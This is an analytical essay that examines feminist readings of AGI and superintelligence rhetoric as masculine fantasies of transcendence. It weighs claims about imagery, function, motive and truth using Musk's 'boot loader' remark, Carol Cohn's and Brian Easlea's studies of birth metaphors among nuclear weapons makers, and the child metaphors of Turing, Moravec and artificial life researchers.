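# Feminist readings of AGI and superintelligence as masculine fantasies of transcendence

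## What the critique says about AI builders

Some feminist scholars read the way AI builders talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as a masculine fantasy of transcendence. AGI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at about human level. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. By transcendence, the critics mean escape from the human condition of being born, dependent, embodied and mortal. They call the fantasy masculinist, whether or not the speaker is a man, because it rests on ideals coded as male, such as mastery, self-sufficiency and detachment.

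A remark by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, illustrates the critique. On 3 August 2014 he posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and added that this was "increasingly probable". Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay sympathetic to the idea, explains that a boot loader is the small program that runs when someone switches a computer on, readies the machine for the main program and then goes idle. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, set the post beside another from the same day, in which Musk recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and urged great care with AI. So the remark began as a warning. On 2 April 2025 Musk repeated it but no longer expressed hope that it was wrong, writing that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is such a boot loader.

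To a feminist reader, this is a strange account of how a new kind of mind comes into the world, because it leaves out conception, pregnancy and the years of raising a child. The word "biological" marks the living body as the part to be replaced, and the whole species gives way to something greater. The account contains the critique's main themes: creation without women, escape from the body, and apocalypse combined with salvation.

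Each theme also appears on its own. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates the book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) wrote that all our inventions and theories have gone "through the birth canal of the human intellect", which casts the mind as a mother. *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that Musk told Tesla's shareholders the company's humanoid robots could house human consciousness within that time. In a documentary described in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018), he warned that whoever develops a "godlike" superintelligence could become "an immortal dictator from which we can never escape". Brian Easlea and Carol Cohn developed this way of reading in the 1980s to study the makers and planners of nuclear weapons, before critics applied it to AI. Joanna Zylinska has since responded to the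 apocalyptic strand with what she calls a feminist counterapocalypse.

### The builders' vocabulary

Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and scores systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing that human cognition is not really general. It also objects, for technical rather than feminist reasons, that Hassabis's wording leaves out the body by excluding physical tasks such as moving around. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, does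 draw on feminist scholarship, and argues that definitions of AGI present choices about values as if they were technical matters.

The singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving machines change the world too fast for humans to follow. In Bostrom's essay, someone builds an easily modified machine intelligence, or "seed AI". It designs a smarter version of itself, which does the same, each cycle faster than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is the best-known statement of the idea. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought human extinction possible. His happier dream was a universe "filled with benevolent gods", though he did not expect anyone to secure it by building rules into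 the machines. He remarked that he might wish to become one of these gods.

Transhumanism is the movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, lists augmented humans, cyborgs, androids and digital simulants among the modifications of life that transhumanists think worth exploring. Someone can forecast a singularity without being a transhumanist, and many people who want longer lives have no view about superintelligence.

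### Four claims about one sentence

Critics of this kind of talk often make four claims at once, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The boot-loader remark shows how much the claims differ.

Texts can show whether people use gendered images when they talk about AI. This one is limited evidence, since it mentions no father, mother, child or birth, and its subject is the whole of humanity. If anything, the metaphor puts men and women alike in the position of a body that bears something and then has no further part in the story. To call it male-birth imagery (language in which men father or give birth to a technology and women have no part in its creation), a critic would have to show that Musk and those around him habitually speak of AI as offspring, and count the occasions when they do not. Isolated wording is weak evidence. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes, wrote in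 the 1960s that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention "that man need ever make", but that was ordinary usage at the time. Bostrom's phrase "biological man", from 2009, is slightly better evidence.

A further claim, about function, is that these images, if present, make some thoughts and actions easier and others harder, whatever the speaker's motives. A boot loader has nothing to do once the main program runs, so calling humanity a boot loader should make it easy to think of human beings as finished at the handover, and hard to ask who will look after whom, or whether anyone should start the main program. That is plausible, but people have taken the metaphor in opposite directions. Musk first used it to urge caution. The Federalist's *Why Transhumanists Like Elon Musk Can Never Be Conservative* (2025) rejected it on conservative grounds, insisting that humanity is much more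 than that. The author in Arena embraced it, comparing humanity to the immigrants at Ellis Island who left their old cultures behind for their children's sake. That comparison relies on kinship and sacrifice, which the metaphor should have made harder to think about. Evidence for the claim would have to concern effects, and could come from an experiment that gives similar readers the same forecast in different metaphors, or from fieldwork among people who use the language every day.

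Claims that gendered wishes or fears motivate speakers' beliefs or projects are harder still to establish. Here, the claim would be that Musk finds the boot-loader story convincing, or goes on building AI in spite of it, because he wants to bring a mind into being without a mother. In The New York Review of Books' *Against AI* (2026), the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn recalls a friend who asked whether the whole field of AI research, roughly 70 percent male, existed because men envied women's ability to create life. O'Gieblyn writes that the answer was "obviously yes", but admits that she had private doubts. The women she encountered in the field seemed, if anything, more prone than the men to speak of their machines as children they were raising. Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, traced her breakthrough to an insight about how small children learn to see. If women talk this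 way too, male envy cannot fully explain the talk, though it might still draw some men to the work.

A critic can't establish much more from public remarks. *Muskian Futurism*, a scholarly article that reads Musk as a "deferring father figure", describes this kind of reading as "armchair analysis". More ordinary explanations have to be ruled out first. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on the day he wrote the post, so he may simply have found its argument persuasive. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports that Musk still wants to be there to see it. That wish seems to reveal curiosity more than anything about gender. A serious case would need private papers or long interviews, and a comparison of men and women who do the same work and know the same arguments.

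The last claim, about truth, is that the gendered origin of a prediction is a reason to think it false or unsupported. Musk predicts that digital minds will outgrow human ones and that humans will then matter little. The evidence for or against this concerns hardware, algorithms and what people choose to build. Musk's psychology is relevant only because he is one of the people choosing. Similarly, Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030 will prove right or wrong whatever he wanted when he made it. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin alone is the genetic fallacy. A more careful critic could argue that the wish would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, but would then have to address the reasons forecasters give. Good, for example, argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at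 every such activity could design better machines still.

Grba's essay shows how easily critics can conflate claims about imagery, motive and whether predictions are right, even where gender is not the main charge. He writes that AGI and the singularity serve to entertain "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". The phrase describes some imagery and diagnoses a motive, and it leaves the impression that the predictions must be silly. His real case against the predictions rests on other objections, whose strength does not depend on the forecasters' gender. He objects that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world but never explains how such a program would come about. He adds that some scientists hold that intelligence is an evolved biological phenomenon that software cannot simply copy.

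### Reason, science and the cyborg

Critics suspected that an ideal of pure intelligence might be a masculine one before today's AI companies existed. In *The Man of Reason* (1984), the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd traced the ideal of reason through Western philosophy from the Greeks onward. She argued that philosophers had repeatedly defined reason as leaving behind the body, passion and nature, which they associated with women. She did not conclude that truth differs for men and women. Evelyn Fox Keller, who trained as a physicist, went further in *Reflections on Gender and Science* (1985). She held that modern science had pictured the knower as detached from nature and master of it, and she explained the picture's appeal with psychoanalytic accounts of how boys learn to separate from their mothers. In the terms above, Lloyd mostly makes claims about imagery and function, while Keller adds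 one about motive. Later critics of AI draw on both kinds of claim and do not always notice which one they are using.

*Rebuilding Trust* (2021) applies the argument to AI. It reports that feminist work has found the field's notion of intelligence to cover one form of knowing and exclude others traditionally coded as feminine. "Hard" intelligence, meaning logic and rationality, was easier to reproduce in machines, and so came to stand for intelligence as a whole. The historical point is persuasive, but it does not fit every definition. Bostrom's 2009 essay explicitly counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as intelligence. Machines are also no longer limited to "hard" intelligence, since companies now market chatbots to professional women as patient mentors.

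That last observation comes from The Yale Review's *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise*, a reassessment of the essay that complicates the feminist inheritance. When Haraway published "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" in 1985, American feminists tended to regard science and technology as tools of patriarchal oppression, and often linked women with nature. Haraway rejected both views and wrote that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess. Her cyborg was part human and part machine, had no gender or parents, and had no lost wholeness to return to.

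This counts against the simplest form of the critique. If a being without a mother can be a feminist emblem, creating a mind without childbirth is not masculinist for that reason alone. Sophie Lewis, a writer on the feminist left, has even argued for communes that use artificial wombs for gestation. A reader of Haraway would dislike the order of succession in Musk's boot-loader remark, where biology gives way to machines, because the cyborg remains part organism and part machine.

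Haraway's essay contributed to critical posthumanism, which is associated with Katherine Hayles, Rosi Braidotti and Cary Wolfe. The name is confusing because transhumanists also look forward to a posthuman future, and Vinge wrote of a "Post-Human era". Transhumanists keep the idea of a self-sufficient human subject, a rational individual who owns himself and could in principle do without his present body, and they want to upgrade him. Wolfe therefore described transhumanism as an intensification of humanism. Critical posthumanists deny that this self-sufficient individual ever existed, because people have always depended on other people, animals and tools.

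Musk's remarks illustrate the difference between transhumanism and critical posthumanism. Axios reported in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* that he thinks people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. This view is transhumanist in spirit because it treats merging as an upgrade that lets humans keep competing with AI. But in remarks collected on organism.earth, he also says that any company is in effect a cybernetic collective of people and machines, and that Google together with its users is another. A critical posthumanist could accept that description but would disagree with Musk that merging is the best case, because posthumanists think humans were never self-contained beings that a merger could save.

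### Whom the critics mean

The phrase "AI builders" loosely covers founders such as Musk, researchers such as Li, and forecasters such as Vinge and Bostrom, whose influence comes from their arguments rather than from running a laboratory. Popular versions of the critique mostly ignore these differences. The Elysian's *Maybe women should design our sci-fi future* describes everyone building current technologies as boys who love spaceships, a claim that O'Gieblyn's figure is enough to refute.

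The phrase also covers both people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it. An essay from the Social Science Research Council treats them as disagreeing about the ending of the same story, since both expect a singularity but the optimists foresee abundance and the "doomers" foresee ruin. Grouping them together makes some sense. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are building the systems they warn about, and argues that both hopeful and fearful predictions bring them money and authority. That account fits Musk well enough. But it also competes with the feminist explanation, because a founder who wants investment has a reason to talk about godlike machines that has nothing to do with masculinity.

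The critique fits some AI builders badly. Konstantinou's *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky devoted himself as a young man to creating superintelligence. He later became one of the best-known people warning against it. Google co-founder Larry Page, by contrast, once argued to Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* retells that exchange, yet it presents the company heads and the longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) as a single anti-human tendency, and says that longtermists would want to ward off AI regulation. The same article reports that the investor Peter Thiel, who has said that people who regulate AI do the Antichrist's work, once suggested that Bostrom might be the Antichrist. It supposes that Bostrom's support for AI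 safeguards was among the reasons. Bostrom can hardly represent opposition to AI regulation if Thiel sees him as a supporter of it.

A claim about imagery can cover all these groups if someone checks each group's texts, but a claim about motive is harder to generalize. The wish to live forever may help explain why one person expects superintelligence to save him, but it does not explain why another expects it to kill him. A critic who replies that this fear is the same wish in disguise is making a further claim, which the evidence about the first person does not support.

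## Birth metaphors in the atomic bomb project

O'Gieblyn's friend wondered whether men build artificial minds because they envy women's ability to create life. Critics had asked a similar question much earlier about the men who built the atomic bomb. Brian Easlea offered an answer in *Fathering the Unthinkable* (1983), a book about masculinity, scientists and the nuclear arms race. He disputed the official claim that the West needed nuclear weapons against Soviet aggression. He thought the Soviet Union was extremely unpleasant to its own citizens, but that the United States was far more aggressive abroad. He also did not expect economics to explain everything. His work on witch-hunting and the rise of science had persuaded him that economic causes could not account for the intensity and brutality of persecution, and that gender identity and sexual attitudes mattered too.

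Easlea connects witch-hunts with nuclear warheads through an ideal of the scientist. Knowt's *Easlea, Brian, Patriarchy, Scientists and Nuclear Warriors*, a set of unsigned study notes on a separate essay of his, outlines the argument. Easlea had trained as a physicist and had ruled out weapons work on moral grounds. He argued that modern science grew up with a picture of nature as a woman for men to conquer. Physics remained overwhelmingly male and competitive, and he thought this competitiveness helped to drive the arms race. Part of his evidence was the language of weapons scientists, including their talk of fathers and babies.

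The steps in Easlea's argument need different kinds of evidence. Old texts can show that natural philosophers wrote about nature as a woman, but not that a masculine ideal led a physicist to join the bomb project in 1943. He may also have feared that Germany would get the weapon first. Easlea treated gender as one cause among several, which makes his claim easier to believe but harder to test, because it is compatible with almost any mixture of other motives.

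One possible test of Easlea's claim is who joined the project and who refused. Broadhead (2009), a political scientist, was responding to a book that celebrated the women of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. She thought the celebration misguided and dangerous, and defended the men and women scientists who had refused to take part. Both sexes were therefore among those who joined and those who refused. Easlea could reasonably answer that he is describing the ideals of an institution, which women can serve and men can reject. But that answer gives up the most striking part of his claim, envy of childbirth, which particular men would have to feel.

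### Cohn among the strategists

Cohn (1987) based *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* on fieldwork. In the summer of 1984 she was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons, strategy and arms control. The lecturers were "defense intellectuals", civilians who move between government, universities and think tanks and develop theories of how to deter or fight a nuclear war. Cohn then spent a year as a participant observer at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She attended lectures, talked with analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training. She also treated the changes in her own thinking as data, as she explained in *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version of the article.

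Some feminists had argued that what the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott called "missile envy" helped drive the nuclear build-up. Cohn had always found this explanation "uncomfortably reductionist", but she was unprepared for how openly the men at the workshop used language that seemed to support it. A professor explained that the new MX missile would go into the newest silos because nobody would put the nicest missile in "a crummy hole". Another described India's nuclear explosion as "losing her virginity". On a submarine, an officer grinned and asked the visitors whether they wanted to "pat the missile".

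But Cohn did not draw conclusions about what these men wanted. "Individual motivations cannot necessarily be read directly from imagery," she wrote, because the imagery comes from the wider culture and not from the people who use it. The patting could be a gesture of sexual possession, but people also pat babies and dogs, and a missile that one can pat no longer seems deadly. In a report on a nuclear conference, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quoted her caution to explain why someone who calls a missile tube "neutered" is voicing widely held assumptions and not a private confusion.

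Easlea explains the arms race partly by what men want. Cohn relies on his documentation, but she liked many of the strategists, whom she found charming, funny and decent, and she wanted to know how their way of talking made it possible for such people to do their work.

### Babies, boys and duds

Most of Cohn's examples of male-birth imagery come from books about the bomb, not from her fieldwork. The earliest is a telegram that Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at Berkeley, sent in December 1942 to the physicists in Chicago who had just produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction: "Congratulations to the new parents. Can hardly wait to see the new arrival." Cohn found it in Herbert Childs's biography of Lawrence. She also writes that people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it "Oppenheimer's baby", after the laboratory's director, but she cites no source. Richard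 Feynman, who worked there, wrote in a memoir that while he was on leave after his wife's death, he received a telegram telling him the day "the baby" was expected.

In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, was with the Allied leaders at Potsdam when a cable brought news of the first successful test. The cable, which Cohn attributes to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said a doctor was confident that "the little boy is as husky as his big brother". It added that the light in the boy's eyes was visible as far as one country house and his screams audible as far as another. Stimson passed the news to Winston Churchill in a note that read "Babies satisfactorily born", which Cohn takes from Churchill's history of the war. Seven years later Edward Teller announced the first hydrogen bomb test to Los Alamos in a telegram with the words "It's a boy", for which Cohn cites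 Easlea.

People at the Livermore weapons laboratory called the hydrogen bomb "Teller's baby". Those who wanted to belittle Teller's role said he was only its mother. In a biography that Cohn cites, the physicist Hans Bethe called Stanislaw Ulam the father and Teller the mother, because Teller had carried the baby for quite a while. Cohn also describes Ulam as inseminating Teller with the idea, but Bethe's remark, as she quotes it, doesn't mention insemination.

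The people who made the bomb used birth imagery, but some of the examples reveal little about gender. People call all sorts of cherished projects their baby. Lawrence congratulated "parents", and one of the Chicago physicists, Leona Woods, was a woman. The insult to Teller is better evidence, because it works only if fathering an idea counts for more than carrying it to term. A joke that Cohn takes from Robert Jungk's history of the atomic scientists is also better evidence. Before the early tests, when the scientists did not know whether the bombs would work, they said they hoped for a boy and not a girl, where "girl" meant a dud.

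Cohn also thinks that birth imagery explains the names "Little Boy" and "Fat Man", the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This is less convincing, since "Fat Man" does not describe a baby. The physicist Robert Serber, who said he had chosen the names, recalled taking "Fat Man" from Sydney Greenstreet's character in *The Maltese Falcon* to suit the bomb's round shape. "Little Boy" was a smaller bomb related to an abandoned design called "Thin Man".

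Secrecy accounts for some of the messages. Feynman's telegram and the Potsdam cable had to hide their meaning from strangers, and families often announced births by telegram, so a baby made good cover whether or not the senders envied mothers. The Potsdam cable also used the baby's eyes and screams to tell Stimson how far the flash and the noise had reached. Secrecy explains why the senders used a code, but not why they chose birth. The physicist Arthur Compton used a different code when he reported the Chicago chain reaction by telephone, saying that "the Italian navigator", meaning Enrico Fermi, had landed in the new world. Secrecy also doesn't explain the jokes about girls and duds or the quarrel over whether Teller was the mother, since neither required a code.

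Compton's call also shows a gap in Cohn's method. She collected messages about babies but did not count messages about anything else, so readers cannot tell whether birth was the project's main image or one of many. Anyone who collects birth metaphors from AI builders will face the same problem.

Nearly all the examples date from between 1942 and 1952 and concern the people who built the weapons. The strategists Cohn studied came a generation later and did not build weapons. To show that the imagery had survived, she offers one remark from a visit to the US Space Command, where an officer said that his unit would do "the motherhood role" for a satellite system, meaning tracking and maintenance. That is weak support for her conclusion that the idea of male birth was "thoroughly incorporated into the nuclear mentality". She also relaxes her own rule when she introduces the birth images as suggesting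 "men's desire to appropriate from women the power of giving life", a claim about motive that is no better founded than the missile envy explanation.

### Anthropologists at the weapons laboratories

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent longer with the people who designed the weapons. He had feared for years that he would die in a nuclear war. Then, according to MIT News, he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and was so impressed that he moved to Livermore in 1987 to begin fieldwork. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), Gusterson found that many of the scientists were Christians convinced that their work was moral, and that a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. Because of secrecy, he had to rely on interviews instead of watching people at work, as a review of the book on Danny Reviews points out.

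Gusterson treated nuclear tests as a ritual that helped turn newcomers into weapons scientists. He found that the laboratory's culture kept the weapons' medical effects out of view and encouraged people to identify with machines more than with bodies. In an interview with Caldicott for Guernica, he said that most of the scientists were quite sure nobody would ever use the weapons. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton has called that belief a form of denial.

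These findings suggest a simpler reason why a designer might talk about a bomb as a child. He has worked on it for years, expects that it will never kill anyone, and belongs to a community that gathers to see whether it works. He would naturally feel pride and affection for it. He could also envy mothers, but that envy is not needed to explain anything Gusterson found.

Another anthropologist, Joseph Masco, recorded how Los Alamos scientists spoke about the ageing warheads they began maintaining after the United States stopped testing in 1992. According to a passage of his quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, they said that weapons have "birth defects", need "care and feeding", "get sick", "retire" and have "autopsies". Masco sees this language as part of a long effort to domesticate nuclear technology by giving machines a life course. On this reading, birth is the first stage of a metaphor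 that continues through illness and old age. A wish to take over women's power to give life would not explain the talk of retirement and autopsies.

Masco's reading does not explain why the scientists of the 1940s wanted a boy. Ordinary contempt for girls would explain it, again without implying that the scientists wished to give birth. But his account does support Cohn on the effect of such language. He observes that scientists now talk about the bomb's body as fragile, rather than the human bodies it threatens. Cohn had noticed the same reversal among the strategists, who called the destruction of one American warhead by another "fratricide" and worried about the "survivability" of missiles.

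### What learning the language did

Cohn coined the word "technostrategic" for the strategists' vocabulary because their thinking followed changes in weapons technology and borrowed its methods, such as mathematical modelling and game theory. Much of the vocabulary was bland. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, and the dead were "collateral damage". Other terms were playful, such as "slick'ems" and "glick'ems", the strategists' pronunciations of the initials for submarine-launched and ground-launched cruise missiles.

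Her main finding is that learning to talk this way changed how she thought and felt about nuclear weapons. She had fun with the words, which were quick and racy, and knowing them admitted her to a small circle of people with secrets. Mastering them also gave her a sense of control over a technology that nobody could really control. The more conversations she joined, the less she feared nuclear war. Eventually she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

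Cohn attributes much of this to the position in which technostrategic language puts its speakers. They talk as people who might use nuclear weapons, never as people who might be killed by them. She compares two accounts of a nuclear attack. A novel by Hisako Matsubara, based on survivors' memories, describes black, faceless figures screaming in the dust. An American general lists the blackouts and damaged equipment that would make it hard to keep communications open. The comparison is a little unfair, since the general was discussing communications and Matsubara was not, but Cohn's point is that technostrategic language has no way to express what Matsubara describes.

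The columnist Charles Krauthammer imagined an agreement under which every American and Soviet missile carried a single warhead. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, so if each side started with 2,500 missiles and one fired 1,000, it would destroy 500 and have 1,500 left against the other's 2,000. Krauthammer concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". Cohn replied that perhaps a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated the country under attack while the aggressor's was still untouched. His sentence made sense to her only when she realized that its subject was the weapons and that the calculation left out people.

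A strategist could defend the calculation as a way to find arrangements in which neither side gains by striking first, which would prevent those deaths if it succeeded. Cohn's better objection is that leaders' reasons for starting a war include political aims and fears that a count of surviving missiles leaves out. The calculation may therefore be wrong about deterrence, besides omitting the deaths a war would cause.

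The language also limited what she could say. When she asked well-informed questions in plain English, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used phrases such as "escalation dominance", they answered seriously and at length, but she could no longer express her own concerns. The vocabulary had no word for peace, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest term was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance between weapons systems.

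Cohn's account is good evidence of how her own thinking changed, and she saw nearly everyone around her take the same pleasure in the words. It is weaker evidence that the words caused the change, because she had also spent a year among likeable people who discussed the subject calmly. The workshop had also housed its guests in luxury and seated them at lunch with prominent politicians. People who deal with something frightening every day often grow used to it, whatever they call it. To isolate the effect of the language, a researcher would need a comparison group of newcomers who learned the same facts in plain words.

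Most of these effects also do not depend on gendered imagery. Acronyms and missile counts would keep people from thinking about the dead even without sexual jokes. The sexual imagery seems to have the narrower effect of making restraint look weak or ridiculous. When New Zealand closed its ports to nuclear-armed ships, a retired American general attacked the decision in a column titled "Nuclear Virginity". A lecturer defined disarmament as getting rid of "all your stuff", which Cohn takes to mean emasculation.

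The function of the birth imagery is harder to establish. Cohn suggests that it lets people see destruction as creation, and quotes William Laurence, a journalist at the first atomic test, who heard in the explosion "the first cry of a new-born world". But the same explosion reminded Robert Oppenheimer, who was called the father of the bomb, of a line about becoming Death. Cohn gives no example of anyone who thought less about the victims because he had called the bomb a child.

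### Women, critics and decisions

Cohn describes both women and men, and both supporters and opponents of the arms race, learning to speak technostrategic language and enjoying it. She opposed American nuclear policy herself, yet she became excited by a new strategic argument against using the weapons first, and was then appalled that she had forgotten the moral argument. This fits the idea of a masculinist language, whose speakers need not be men. It also means that the language can affect speakers who have no masculine wishes.

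Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, recalls reading Cohn's article in 2016 for a class at Wellesley, a women's college, where everyone in the discussion was a woman. She took the vocabulary as a dare, learned it, and became a scholar of nuclear strategy. In time, she writes, she was "inoculated" to the language. She has caught herself growing impatient with newcomers who recoil from the jargon and fall silent, which she blames on her own indoctrination. Neither the all-female classroom nor Cohn's warning prevented this change. Her account does not independently confirm Cohn's, because she had learned from Cohn what to look for in herself.

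Larkin is also more forgiving than many of Cohn's readers. She points out that every field has its insider language and that most people in hers want to reduce the danger of nuclear war. She thinks some detachment is probably necessary for anyone who does this work. The language also does not always keep the victims out of the conversation. The closest she has seen nuclear policy professionals come to a fistfight was over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear exchange.

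Cohn is unsure whether such language affects what governments do. Early in the article she writes that technostrategic language "both reflects and shapes" American nuclear strategy. By the end she suspects that it mostly works as a "gloss" that makes decisions look rational after officials have taken them for different reasons. If so, the language may change how strategists think and feel but have little influence on which weapons a country builds. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists* (2023) criticizes scholars for often citing the article but doing little to follow it up. Larkin still considers it an open question whether sanitized language makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

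## Birth metaphors and insider language among AI builders

The bomb makers' baby messages were mostly about the moment they learned whether the device worked. Computer scientists compared machines to children before artificial intelligence had a name, and they usually had in mind what comes after the birth. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write out an adult mind, provided they never had to throw anything away. Instead of a program that simulates the adult mind, he asked, "why not rather try to produce one which simulates the child's?" Teachers could educate this "child machine" with rewards and punishments. The experimenter would try one design after another and keep those that learned well, a process Turing compared to natural selection, but faster.

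Turing's child machine has teachers and something like heredity, but no mother or father. The experimenter's job is closer to a breeder's or a schoolmaster's than a parent's. Turing wanted a child because programming an adult would take too long, and that is enough to explain the passage.

Turing compared building machines with having children in a different part of the paper, in reply to the objection that God gives souls only to human beings. He wrote that the builders would not be usurping God's power to create souls "any more than we are in the procreation of children". In both cases, according to the passage as collected on organism.earth, people would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing was teasing, though out of context the comparison seems to put programming on a level with fathering. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* observes that he poked fun at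 religion in the paper, and Copeland, in *Introduction*, quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered him reading parts of it aloud with a smile. The argument also depends on procreation being ordinary and blameless, something that mothers and fathers do every day, and gives no sign that Turing wanted to do without mothers.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is a better example for the critics. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected intelligent machines to outgrow their makers and seek their own fortunes, while humans, their "aged parents", faded away. In a passage that Urbanomic's *After the Machine Child* dates to the 1990s, he writes that machines will learn our skills and share our values, and so "can be viewed as children of our minds". In this metaphor the mind is the parent, and bodies play no part in reproduction. Because parents generally hope their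 children will outlive them, the metaphor also lets Moravec present the end of human dominance as a family succession rather than a disaster. This is consoling only if the machines do share human values, which people who fear superintelligence doubt.

Journalists also use family terms. They call Geoffrey Hinton the "godfather of AI", a title that WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) attributes to how much later technology rests on his work on neural networks. That work earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives Bengio the same title. Fei-Fei Li is the "godmother", and the godfather and godmother shared a stage in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to The Current's *AI pioneers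 are split on the technology’s risk to jobs*.

A godparent sponsors someone else's child, so the title "godfather" leaves the parents unnamed, but people easily hear "father" in it. In October 2026, the Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika explained "godfather" to its readers with a word for father. This is some evidence of how the public pictures invention, but very little evidence of what the inventors want. Hinton dislikes the idea of a lone creator. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that without him the field might have lost "a week or two".

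### Envy and artificial life

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who became a critic of AI, accused some of the field's extremists of "uterus envy" in a 2006 interview. He had written in 1988 that AI researchers were "big children" who had not given up their "sandbox fantasies". Jansen (2022), in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, cites both remarks to support her argument that the field's language was masculinist. Weizenbaum knew the people he was describing, which gives his opinion some weight, but he was still guessing at their motives.

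Jansen's evidence is what she calls paratexts, the manifestos, programme statements and interviews in which AI scientists explained their work to outsiders. She points out that these outsiders included the agencies that funded it. That gave the scientists a practical reason to use grand language about new minds and the next step in evolution, since they needed money for research that had not yet produced much. It also makes paratexts poor evidence of how researchers talked among themselves.

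For *Silicon Second Nature* (1998), the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial life researchers, chiefly at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. The field took shape in the late 1980s, when, as Jansen recounts, scientists disappointed with programming intelligence as logic turned to biological models. They wrote programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for space in a computer's memory, and some of the scientists believed these programs were alive. Most of the people Helmreich met were white men, and many had no religion.

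They nevertheless talked about creation in biblical terms, and some described themselves as gods of the worlds on their machines. One of Helmreich's main cases is Tierra, a simulation by the biologist Thomas Ray. Ray wrote a single self-copying program, named it the "ancestor", put it into computer memory he called the "soup" and let its descendants evolve. Helmreich saw in this an old idea of conception, studied by the anthropologist Carol Delaney, that the father's seed carries the form of the new life and the mother is only the soil. On his reading, the programmer provides the seed and the computer's memory receives it.

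Helmreich's record of the god talk is good evidence about imagery, because he heard it at first hand. The reading of Tierra is more doubtful. Ray could have taken both "ancestor" and "soup" from evolutionary biology, where neither word has much to do with fathers. But he did choose to start from one hand-written seed, while other researchers tried to get self-copying programs to emerge from random code. Helmreich's main conclusion doesn't depend on envy. He inferred that researchers had built familiar ideas about kinship, sex and creation into their programs and then mistook the results for facts about life in general. This claim is about how those ideas affected the results, so one could test it by changing the assumptions and seeing whether the results hold. But it concerns a small 1990s community, few of whose members went on to build today's AI systems.

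### The wish for a motherless child

The theorist Irina Aristarkhova uses the term "auto-genetic desire" for the wish to produce children without mothers, by will and intellect alone. She connects it with a wider cultural anxiety about the maternal, which she sees in philosophers' and scientists' hopes of creating themselves. When people pursue the same fantasy through technology, she calls it "ectogenetic desire", after ectogenesis, the growth of a fetus outside the body.

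The Urbanomic essay applies this diagnosis to Turing's child machine and Moravec's mind children. Its most recent example is Avi Loeb, who leads the Galileo Project, a search for signs of alien technology. In 2021 Loeb wrote that people should be proud of AI systems "as if they were our children", educate them in human values and send them to distant stars, where they could reproduce using 3-D printers. The essay finds the same motherless birth in philosophy, AI research and popular culture.

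That is largely right as a description of the imagery, since none of the three passages mentions a mother. But they don't mention fathers either, and Turing and Loeb write most about schooling. Turing had a practical reason for his proposal and Loeb is not an AI builder, so neither tells us much about why people in the industry do what they do. To show that such a desire motivates them, one would need to find researchers who chose the child metaphor over a good alternative because it left women out.

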